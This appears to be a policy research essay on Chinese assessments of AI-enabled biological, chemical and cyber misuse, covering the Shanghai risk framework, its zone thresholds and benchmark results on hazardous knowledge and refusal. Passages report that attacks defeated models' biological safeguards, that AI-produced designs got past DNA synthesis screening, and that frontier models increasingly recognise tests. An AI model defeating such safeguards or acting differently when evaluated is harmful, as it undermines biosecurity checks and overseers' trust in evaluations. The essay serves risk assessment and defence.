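The other four essays barely address the objection. Sun mentions that terrorists lack technology and resources, but he means that they would struggle to master complex AI systems.

Outside the collection, the signatories of NTI's statement wrote that building an engineered virus from an AI design is "not trivial", but that the technological barriers keep falling. *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, a British account from Engineering Biology in Cambridge, describes exercises in which language models gave no explicit weapons instructions but gave useful guidance on planning. It similarly concludes that AI might not transform the threat, but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

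Experience should matter most in troubleshooting, so troubleshooting is a harder test of the objection that AI cannot make up for a lack of experience. Liu Xia's *人类如何阻止生物AI工具"黑化"*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports a study by the American non-profit SecureBio. People with weak backgrounds in biology used frontier models to diagnose problems in virology experiments and write code for laboratory robots, and they matched or beat some doctoral researchers. But these tasks can be done at a keyboard, so the narrower objection that AI cannot replace hands-on laboratory skill still stands.

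In April 2026, Bengio, Yao, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua and other scientists met in London and signed a joint statement, which Tsinghua published as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They wrote that by mid-2025 AI systems could help non-experts with "some steps of laboratory work". This claim is inconsistent with a strict version of the objection, but help with some steps falls far short of the ability to make a weapon.

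In August, Xiao hosted a CISS podcast, *AI × Bio* (2026), in which she and two guests discussed how to measure what a user really gains from AI, beyond checking whether a model refuses. This brought CISS closer to the question that its earlier essays mostly passed over.

### Altered models and a rising threat level

Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, is more worried about how people modify models after release. According to AI Safety in China's summary of her journal essay, she argues that models retrained to remove their safety measures make dangerous biological materials technically easier to obtain and reconstruct, which increases the risk of bioterrorism.

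A model that is poor at biology will still be poor at it after someone removes its refusals, unless that person also trains it on specialist material. The size of the risk Xiao Xi describes therefore depends on how good the best open-weight models are at biology, which has to be tested.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of CBRN misuse had risen from "low" to "medium", according to Concordia AI. He had also written of an upgraded CBRN risk level in his 2025 essay *抓住人工智能大机遇*, published in *Science & Technology Review*.

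Concordia's account of the lecture doesn't give a scale for this rating or mention a test behind it, and the rating means little without a scale. OpenAI used the same two words in 2024, when it rated CBRN risk as low for GPT-4o and medium for o1-preview. Zhang may have been repeating OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

The London statement gives better reason to think the risk has risen. Its signatories say that in two years frontier models went from performing well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing experimental protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. They add that controlled studies found that using AI models gave a substantial gain over internet access alone in writing virology protocols.

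A Chinese team has proposed an explicit scale, though not for CBRN weapons in particular. Jia Kun, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, score each risk from 1 to 9 on five factors and combine them into two numbers:

- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

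Their worked example is a search engine's chatbot that gave wrong information about medicines. It scores 9 for both damage and affected users, so its impact is 9. Scores of 7, 8 and 6 on the other factors give a likelihood of 7.2. Together, the impact and likelihood make it a high risk.

The practical-skill objection would relate to the exploitability factor in this formula, which is higher when an attack takes less skill. A hypothetical biological attack with an impact of 9 and a score of 2 on each of the other three factors would have a likelihood of 2. If AI made the attack easy enough to raise exploitability to 6, the likelihood would rise to 3.6.

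Jia and colleagues would not use the formula this way. They leave out catastrophic risks, which combine very low probability with very high impact and deep uncertainty, and want specialists to assess them separately. They also sort deliberate attacks by technique. The categories closest to misuse are manipulating a model with prompts and "service abuse", which covers overuse of a model service or deployment against the rules. Neither naturally fits a user who asks for help in attacking someone else.

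The formula also gives hidden attacks a lower likelihood, because an attack that is hard to notice scores low for discoverability. This is odd, since the team elsewhere treats concealment as making an attack worse.

### Chinese arguments and Western data

Jia and colleagues drew on 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, of which 210 came from the United States, 143 from China, 93 from the European Union and 77 from elsewhere. The Chinese share is large by the standards of the field. But the cases cover every kind of failure, and in 255 of them the model went wrong without any malicious outsider.

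The CISS scholars rely much more on foreign evidence. Only one of Sun's 32 footnotes cites a publication in Chinese. He also cites the anti-terrorism body of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group to which China belongs, but the page he cites reports the views of American experts. Xiao Qian's evidence on weapons is all American or international.

Li Qiang is the exception, citing CAICT, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a long list of Chinese laws and rules. He counts 57 national and industry standards on AI safety by June 2025, and 18 companies that disclosed 43 safety practices between them. These figures describe what China has done about AI risk in general and do not show whether any of it would stop a terrorist. Li lists the Biosecurity Law and mentions its incident-reporting requirement, but he does not explain how the law would apply to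 a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

In the World Internet Conference's 2025 report on AI safety, Zeng Yi's expert group also used outside data, citing a European Union count of 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024 to support the claim that malicious use of AI is rising. One year's total cannot show a rise, and the count covers cyberattacks in general, whether or not they involved AI.

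Relevant Chinese tests existed by March 2026, including those in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical reports, but none of the six essays cites them. This may be because the authors mostly study international relations and law, and some were writing for Americans, who might find RAND more persuasive. Agreement between Chinese and American scholars is less impressive if both rely on the same RAND paper.

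### Where Xiao Qian sees disagreement

According to Xiao Qian, there is broad international agreement that AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, that CBRN misuse is less probable but extremely severe, and that humans must keep meaningful control. In her view, people still disagree about whether to judge a risk by the intentions of those involved or by its effects on the whole system.

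Xiao connects the disagreement with the difference between "AI safety" and "AI security". Her examples of a shift towards security are British and American, though she does not assign one view to China and the other to the West. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration strengthened its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the British institute's old and new names are identical in Xiao's Chinese, and she has to add the English to show the change. She calls this shift *anquanhua* (安全化), "securitisation", which suggests turning a subject into a matter of national security.

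Xiao accepts that these changes make sense domestically, but thinks they have weakened international cooperation because talk of national security easily turns into rivalry. She made a similar criticism in May in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (Xiao, 2026).

Her distinction leads to different policy proposals. Chan starts from intentions and so aims to find malicious users, proposing that China and the United States share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. Xiao holds that the danger comes largely from the spread of capability, whatever anyone intends, so her proposals concern which capabilities developers should release. The two approaches are compatible, but only Chan's requires rival governments to exchange intelligence.

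Other Chinese analysts worry more about states than about terrorists. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a security think tank that Western analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she warned in a 2025 interview about losing control over self-learning AI and about great powers misjudging each other. Her argument was sharply critical of American policy, and the newsletter's account of it does not mention terrorists or criminals.

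Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk has become an international competition in which countries and companies promote accounts that suit them. This applies to Dong's colleagues too, since it is convenient for Chinese scholars to conclude that Western security policy is the obstacle to cooperation, though that conclusion may still be correct.

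### Controlling materials, models and people

Zheng argues that terrorists have not acquired nuclear weapons because materials are strictly controlled, governments are responsible for companies and people on their territory, and the major powers agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng doubts that AI can be controlled the way nuclear materials are, because models are cheap, commercial and easy to copy.

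This argument holds for cyberattacks, where a model and a computer may be all an attacker needs. It holds less well for biology, because a bioterrorist still has to obtain physical materials. Michael O'Hanlon, who also replied to Chan on the Brookings website, suggests screening people who seek advanced tools for DNA synthesis. The signatories in London called for mandatory screening of synthesis as an immediate priority. None of the six CISS essays proposes such screening, which is surprising given their concern about biological weapons.

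Sun proposes placing powerful models under multilateral export controls and having cloud companies check the background of customers who train large models. He takes both ideas from American export rules, though he says such rules mainly serve to win a technological competition. Sun also wants developers to remain responsible for their open models after release, but he does not explain how they could do so.

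Lu recommends a binding convention modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models and provide funds to help countries comply. But anyone with a hard drive can copy a model, whereas someone had to keep manufacturing the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol.

Xiao Qian's plan for open models is more workable. Developers would openly release models with general reasoning and coding ability, but restrict those with proven CBRN capability or an advanced ability to deceive. One general-purpose model may have all of these abilities, which would make the plan hard to apply. The London signatories, like TC260, want developers of open-weight models to keep dangerous biology out of the training data, but the signatories say this is not a lasting solution by itself.

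They also want only verified users to have access to the most dangerous biological data. Xiao Xi complains that developing countries already struggle to access databases they need for biosafety. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict when the same database could help vaccine designers and would-be attackers. Xiao Xi hopes for a solution through the United Nations, but notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding way to verify compliance.

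CISS records that in May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which had been one of Zheng's requests.

Tianjin University's biosafety centre concentrates on people who already have the practical skills. Its 2021 guidelines, which predate ChatGPT, set out ten principles covering areas such as ethics, training, research management, publication and institutional duties. They offer no protection against an amateur with a chatbot, who answers to no institution. They are more relevant to the sophisticated attacker described in the 2025 statement, who has probably worked in a laboratory where colleagues might notice something wrong.

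Zhang Weiwen, who signed that statement, is well placed to influence Chinese laboratories. AI-HSS (2025), a centre at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, lists him as deputy director of the national key laboratory for synthetic biology and chief scientist of a national research programme in the field. Chinese and American experts also agree on the need for laboratory oversight. After a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly called for stronger oversight and responsible practice to prevent accidents or misuse as AI changes biotechnology.

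## How the Shanghai framework turns a threat into a test

The Tsinghua essayists disagreed about which attackers to fear, and they rarely tested their claims about what AI adds to the threat. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already published a method for testing such claims, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models.

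Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. That November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion to version 2.0. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that grew out of Tsinghua University.

The framework puts into practice the "AI-45° Law", which the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, first presented in 2024. Despite its name, the law is a goal for safety to improve in step with capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

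### Six steps from risk to release

1. Identify the risks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* page lists misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risk, which arises from a poor fit between technology and institutions.
2. Set thresholds, the red and yellow lines.
3. Analyse the model. Developers predict its abilities before training, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.
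4. Evaluate the results and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigate the risk, then evaluate again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Govern the process through risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility.

Setting thresholds before testing is sensible because a developer that sees the results first may be tempted to decide that whatever its model can do is acceptable.

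### Environment, threat source and capability

"Terrorists might use a chatbot" is too vague to test. The Shanghai framework breaks such a threat into three parts, a method called E-T-C analysis.

The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including the users, the rules that apply to them and any oversight. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. In misuse this is a malicious person or group, but in other cases it may be a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, without additional safeguards, that makes the harm possible. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly determine whether an attack can succeed.

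Chen and colleagues applied this to cyberattacks in the technical report that accompanied the framework. The environments they describe include criminals' anonymous servers, a large network of hijacked computers and a secret state operation with its own stock of undisclosed software flaws. The attackers range from people who want to automate cheap attacks to state-backed groups that strike several strategic targets at once.

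They then turned these descriptions into tests they could run. For the first, they chose a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" who uses an AI agent to attack known flaws. The environment was an isolated computer with standard hacking tools and internet access. They measured capability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

At this stage, the agent works through the challenges alone, without a human attacker. Chen and colleagues write that such challenges precisely measure how much a human user gains, but the results are better evidence of the agent's own capability than of uplift.

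### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Chen and colleagues describe yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios, each a combination of environment, threat source and capability that could contribute to the outcome.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes one biological red line as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". If this is taken literally, a good textbook might cross the line, and so might the laboratory help that the London signatories dated to mid-2025. Chen and colleagues found in July 2025 that no model had crossed a red line, so they presumably had a much larger effect in mind.

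The Shanghai framework distinguishes two dangers in cyber offence. AI could make human attackers more effective and let less skilled people attempt sophisticated attacks. It could also carry out an entire attack itself, from scouting the target to achieving the final objective. The capture-the-flag challenges test for the first danger, and exercises in which an agent must complete a whole attack test for the second.

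In E-T-C analysis, evidence counts towards a yellow line if it suggests that a model has the ability a threat scenario depends on. In cyber offence, such evidence might be an agent that finds a flaw and then produces a working attack. For biology, the framework prescribes benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. High scores on both would be a reason for concern.

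The evidence may also be inconclusive. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a stronger claim.

| Zone | What the general framework requires | What the companion recommends for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if maliciously altered versions would also be acceptable |
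| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Release in stages, access for vetted researchers or approved uses, or an online service while the developer decides about the weights |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspension or postponement of release until a new evaluation |

A company with an online service can keep selling a yellow-zone model while it checks customers' identities and filters requests, but a company that normally publishes its models' weights has to hold them back, at least for a while.

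Thirteen of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues tested were already open-weight. If any of these belong in the yellow zone for biology, the companion's advice came too late for them. Tse and colleagues say the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host models, must then respond.

### An illustration: a small company's network

In an invented example, a criminal with little technical skill wants to break into a small company's network and demand a ransom. He can follow published instructions but cannot write attack code or retrain a model.

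- Environment: he has downloaded an open-weight coding model and runs it on a rented computer, where no one monitors its use. The company is slow to install security updates.
- Threat source: the criminal himself, who has a motive but lacks skill.
- Capability: the model writes good code and explains known flaws, but it fails when it has to link several steps into a full intrusion.

The model lacks the ability to link the steps, which is the bottleneck, so a reviewer might reasonably choose the green zone. The criminal gets little from the model that he could not get from a search engine and existing hacking tools.

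Now suppose the developer trains a new version that can complete an intrusion from a one-sentence instruction. The table shows how the zone might change, first with the new version and then with one more change to the environment or the threat source.

| Case | Part changed | Plausible zone | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminal downloads the new version | Capability | Yellow | The model supplies the skill he lacked |
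| The developer offers the new version only through an online service that checks identities and watches for attacks | Environment | Green | The service can notice the criminal and close his account |
| A skilled, well-funded gang downloads the new version and adapts it to attack thousands of companies at once | Threat source | Red | The harm grows from a single ransom to widespread disruption |

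A real reviewer would assign the zone to the model rather than to one attack, so the small company represents many like it. The reviewer would also need evidence for each judgement. For example, the online case belongs in the green zone only if the service is good at spotting attackers.

### Open weights reach every attacker

The table treats the criminal and the gang as separate cases, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot control which of them uses the model. Tse and colleagues describe four groups who might use a frontier open-weight model. Ordinary users rely on published tools. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single powerful machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

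An open-weight release reaches all four groups at once, and the groups can help one another. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and republishes it, an unskilled criminal only has to download the result. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it through further training, and setting a lower threshold for dangerous capability than for a closed model.

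This is a reasonable response, but it makes the analysis depend mostly on capability, because the environment and threat source are close to their worst values for any model that anyone can download.

The companion adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Resilience includes measures such as better cyber defences and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb. In the illustration, the new version could move from yellow back to green without any change to the model itself if most small companies installed automatic defences.

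Tse and colleagues write of the resilience of "the receiving society", but a downloadable model is available to every society. A developer in Beijing could judge China's defences adequate and still put a less prepared country at risk. Using the least prepared society as the test would seem consistent with the paper's reasoning about attackers, but it might rule out releasing almost any powerful model.

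### What Western developers' frameworks add

Individual developers published similar documents first. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, traces them to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The Chinese paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as complementing and extending policies such as Anthropic's.

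The frameworks share a basic structure, in which developers describe a threat, test for dangerous capabilities and add protections when a model passes a threshold. Most of them cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and several added harmful manipulation in 2025. They differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave between a worrying test result and the threshold. The yellow line provides such a margin.

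The Shanghai red line quoted above doesn't specify an attacker, so reviewers have to supply one in the E-T-C analysis. The American biological thresholds are more specific. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices who could create known biological or chemical threats with a model's help. Anthropic has one threshold for known types of weapon, where the attacker might have an undergraduate science degree, and another for weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19, where the attacker might be a moderately resourced team with expert support.

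OpenAI also measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new open-weight model with the tools and proprietary models that already exist. If the new model only reproduces something cheap and easy to get, they consider the added risk minimal.

Tse and colleagues' comparison is better for deciding whether one more release matters. But its baseline rises with every release, so a series of models could add a great deal in total even if each adds little. Tse and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. OpenAI avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline date of 2021, though its comparison becomes less informative about any single release as time passes.

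The largest difference is that Western developers apply their frameworks to their own models, while none of the 18 models the Shanghai laboratory tested was its own. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the company's High threshold, but treated the model as if it did, as a precaution. Chen and colleagues were similarly unsure about biology, but they were testing models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and other companies, and the laboratory could not require any of them to add protections.

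*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. They include South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but none are from mainland China. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* named a framework for each of five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

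Z.AI's work on the companion narrows this gap somewhat. When Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, vetted security partners evaluated it first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues give this as an example of staged release. But the companion only makes recommendations and does not commit Z.AI to do the same with its next model.

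A company can revise its own policy, so its promises may not last. Unlike earlier versions, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy does not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

### How much is left to judgement

Two competent reviewers could look at the same test results and put a model in different zones. The framework's critics have reason to worry about this, particularly if one reviewer works for a company that wants to release the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues more generally that advanced AI needs strict thresholds, like other high-risk technologies.

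Tse and colleagues defend the use of judgement. They recommend a "holistic" decision across all four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, because the same capability can be tolerable in one setting and unacceptable in another. They also accept that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

This is a good argument against a single pass mark, but it gives less support to letting the developer decide, since a company's tolerance for risk may reflect what it stands to gain. *Towards AI-45° Law* argues that, in the longer term, scientists need to reach a consensus on where the thresholds should be. Chen and colleagues likewise call their own lines preliminary.

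Developers would have less room for convenient judgements if they stated before each round of tests which results would move a model from green to yellow. Even then, the tests might mislead them. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that common checks can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They recommend a new round of tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. For open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, they also want audits by outsiders with full access to the weights, but they leave developers to arrange them.

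## Controlled tests of biological and chemical misuse

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 report probably contains the most detailed Chinese tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models released by 10 July: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two each from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores reflect only what was available in mid-2025. The tests remain of interest mainly for how the laboratory concluded that it could not rule out the yellow zone, its early-warning range, for most of the models.

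Chen and colleagues write that the most direct way to measure the risk would be to see how much AI improves people's performance. They instead used automated question sets to show where closer study was worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues' threat model has four kinds of attacker. The strongest is an organisation with hundreds of doctoral-level researchers, and the weakest is a novice with less than an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. Groups of tens of researchers and lone specialists fall in between. Chen and colleagues list these attackers under "environment" and use "threat source" for the type of harm, such as easier access to known agents or the design of new ones. The Shanghai framework instead defines the attacker as the threat source.

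The tests covered two abilities, expert knowledge and troubleshooting, chosen with the help of an earlier analysis by Rose and colleagues. Expert knowledge mainly helps with planning and design, and Rose's experts expected trained people to gain the most from it. Troubleshooting helps when an experiment fails, and the experts expected it to help novices significantly as well. The troubleshooting tests are therefore more relevant to the debate over whether a lack of practical skill still stops amateurs.

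### Fixing experiments that fail

BioLP-Bench contains 800 cases based on laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. The protocols contain deliberate mistakes, and the AI model being tested has to find the one that would ruin the experiment. A second AI model marks the answers. ProtocolQA, part of the larger LAB-Bench set, asks multiple-choice questions about how to fix a failed procedure.

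The table gives the main results for troubleshooting and for the knowledge tests discussed below.

| Test | Human experts | Best model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench (finding the fatal mistake) | 38.4% | 45.1%, o4-mini | 2.3%, Llama-3.1-8b |
| ProtocolQA (choosing the right fix) | 79.0% | 76.9%, DeepSeek-R1 | 19.4%, Qwen-2.5-7b |
| WMDP-Biology (hazardous knowledge) | 60.5% | 87.7%, o4-mini | 71.6%, Llama-3.1-8b |
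| WMDP-Chemistry (hazardous knowledge) | 43.3% | 79.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.2%, Llama-3.1-8b |

Chen and colleagues conclude that frontier models "now exceed human expert performance" at finding errors in protocols, but only two of the 18 models did so: OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 44.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close at 37.0%, and no other model scored above about 30%. The experts, who had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience, missed more than three in five of the errors.

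The models also rank differently on the two troubleshooting tests. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the experts on ProtocolQA but found only 20.9% of the mistakes in BioLP-Bench, likely because ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions let a model recognise a fix it would not have thought of on its own. Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible answers, so BioLP-Bench is probably the better guide to how useful a model would be in a laboratory.

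Models did worse on LAB-Bench's 33 hard problems in molecular cloning, the copying and joining of DNA. The best scored 45.5%, compared with 60% for experts. Several other parts of LAB-Bench assume the model can use databases and other tools. The Shanghai testers did not provide these, so the scores on those parts probably understate what the models could do with tools.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better at troubleshooting than ordinary ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.2% on ProtocolQA with its reasoning mode on and 63.0% with it off.

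### Dangerous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for the knowledge a weapons maker might need. Its creators removed the most sensitive material before publishing the set. It includes 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry.

Every model, including those small enough to run on a good home computer, beat the human experts on both parts. Chen and colleagues call this saturation, meaning the models score so high that the test no longer separates the worrying ones from the rest. The human baseline is also limited, because it comes from two experts in each field, who had up to a week but could not look anything up.

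Another experiment tested whether models could identify toxic proteins. The best model, o4-mini, answered 91.0% of 510 questions correctly. Models were much less reliable about the toxicity of small molecules, where the highest score was 62.9%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a widespread ability to predict harmful chemical properties, which seems to overstate the results.

### Which requests the models refused

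The Shanghai testers measured refusal with two sets of harmful requests in biology and chemistry. HarmfulQA contains openly dangerous questions, 297 in biology and 454 in chemistry. SOSBench has 600 prompts in each field that present a hazard in a more realistic scenario. Its hazards come from official sources such as the International Classification of Diseases. The table shows the share of requests that six of the models refused.

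| Model | Biology, HarmfulQA | Biology, SOSBench | Chemistry, HarmfulQA | Chemistry, SOSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning on) | 89.9% | 95.6% | 29.5% | 93.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 74.8% | 45.4% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 100% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 50.4% | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3-32b (reasoning on) | 35.7% | 19.0% | 3.1% | 41.8% |

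Chen and colleagues found that models with similar hazardous knowledge differed widely in how often they refused. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other on WMDP-Biology, but DeepSeek-V3 refused about one in eight of the realistic biological prompts, while Claude refused almost all. The difference in refusals presumably reflects how much effort each developer put into safeguards.

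The chemistry results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call the low refusal rates on HarmfulQA a critical failure. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 30% of the chemical prompts in HarmfulQA and 94% in the other set, and every model except Llama-3.1-8b showed the same pattern. If HarmfulQA's openly dangerous questions were as dangerous as their label implies, cautious models should have refused more of them. Some may be ordinary safety questions that a chemistry teacher would answer, which would make the low refusal rates less alarming.

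With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 95.6% of the realistic biological prompts, up from 67.9%, but Qwen-3-32b's refusal rate on the openly dangerous biological questions fell from 79.1% to 35.7%. These tests therefore don't show that reasoning in general makes a model safer or more dangerous.

### Why the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone

Chen and colleagues proposed a numerical yellow line for each area. For troubleshooting, the line is the experts' average error rate on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, which is 41.3%. A model crosses it if its own average error rate is lower. No model did so on the published scores, though o4-mini came closest at about 45%.

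They still thought that some models might have done so under better testing. Their tests involved little elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, for example with better prompts. A determined attacker might try much harder.

For hazardous biological knowledge, they combined four numbers into a safety score:

- Safety score = average of (100% − WMDP-Biology accuracy), (100% − protein toxicity accuracy), HarmfulQA refusal rate and SOSBench refusal rate
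- Yellow line = (39.5% + 20% + 80% + 80%) ÷ 4, or about 55%

The 39.5% is the experts' error rate on WMDP-Biology. Chen and colleagues chose the other three figures themselves. They used a provisional expert accuracy of 80% on toxicity and a minimum refusal rate of 80% on each set of requests.

Applying this formula to the published results puts 16 of the 18 models on the unsafe side of the line. The exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4, at about 57%, and Llama-3.1-8b, at about 64%. Qwen-3-32b scores lowest, at about 21% with reasoning turned on. A similar formula for chemistry sets the line at 51.3%, and only Llama-3.1-8b scores above it.

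The formula oddly mixes what a model can do with what it is willing to do. A model that got every knowledge question wrong and refused nothing would score 50% and land in the yellow zone, although it would be useless to an attacker. The formula can also overstate safety. Llama-3.1-8b is open-weight, so users can retrain it to stop refusing, which would lower its score to about 20%. Separate lines for capability and refusal would avoid both problems.

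Chen and colleagues did not claim that the 16 models were definitely in the yellow zone. Some of the limitations they acknowledge suggest the tests understated the danger. They tried no elaborate prompting, could not use more hazardous private question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and did not examine models that use specialised biological software or do research on their own.

Other limits could make the tests overstate the danger. Multiple-choice questions poorly represent the open-ended problems an attacker faces. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people who used AI models did no better than people who had only the internet, although GPT-4 could already answer 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions. If a model can match the expert baseline without giving users measurable uplift, passing that baseline is weak evidence of danger. "Unable to rule out" is therefore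 a fair description of what the laboratory knew.

### A gap, then a return to biology

Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues at the laboratory updated the report to version 1.5 in February 2026. They covered cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but ran no new biological or chemical tests. In the introduction, they give four reasons for the update, including stronger models and the spread of agents, but do not explain why they left out biology.

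The overview table in version 1.5 still lists the three biological and chemical experiments, but without the orange marking that shows new or updated work. The laboratory may have meant the 2025 results to stand for the time being. Repeating WMDP on newer models would also have taught it little, since every model had already passed the expert baseline. But the older results do not cover the 13 newer models in the update, such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2, which the laboratory did not assess for biology in that report.

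In July 2026, the laboratory published another study on the subject, *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*. The study tested 14 leading Chinese and American models, found that deliberate attempts to defeat their biological safeguards often succeeded, and called for stronger screening of DNA orders. The 2025 refusal rates came from plain requests, so they probably show the safeguards at their best.

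The paper is unclear about how far its laboratory work went. According to the abstract, the team showed that selected AI designs could be physically made, but the introduction states that biosafety rules kept the team from carrying out the synthesis. Until the laboratory resolves this contradiction, it is safer to treat the designs as computer results.

### The Beijing study of agents and DNA screening

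Another Chinese team, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, took AI plans into a laboratory in 2026 to study whether AI agents could take over steps that used to need a trained molecular biologist. The researchers regard the need for expertise as a layer of defence, according to 东方财富网's *智源研究院测试11款大模型* (2026). That defence weakens if an agent supplies the expertise.

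The study also tested a second layer of defence, the software that companies making DNA to order can use to screen each order for dangerous sequences. The team used the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool from the international biosecurity organisation IBBIS.

China Science Daily's *敲响警钟* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the test was designed. The imagined user has no background in biochemistry but can set up an AI agent and give it publicly available knowledge and general-purpose tools. The agent must then plan the task, produce a design and write instructions for the laboratory work. The team tested 11 commercial models this way.

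All 11 models produced designs that the screening tool failed to stop. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote fairly complete step-by-step laboratory plans. The researchers concluded that AI is lowering the expertise needed to get past DNA synthesis screening, and that the current screening system has a systemic weakness.

They then tested the plans in a controlled laboratory, using harmless stand-ins for four proteins. They built all four, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was as intended. This improves on the question sets, because a plan can pass a computer check and still fail in the laboratory.

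The study's research team did the laboratory work itself, so the result shows only that the plans succeed when trained researchers carry them out. Because the team used harmless stand-ins, the study also cannot show whether a dangerous protein would have kept its effect, or whether anyone could have turned it into a weapon. Neither newspaper account mentions a comparison with people who worked without AI, which would be necessary to measure uplift. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a similar project by American researchers, did include a comparison with experts and found that every agent beat the median expert on three tasks.

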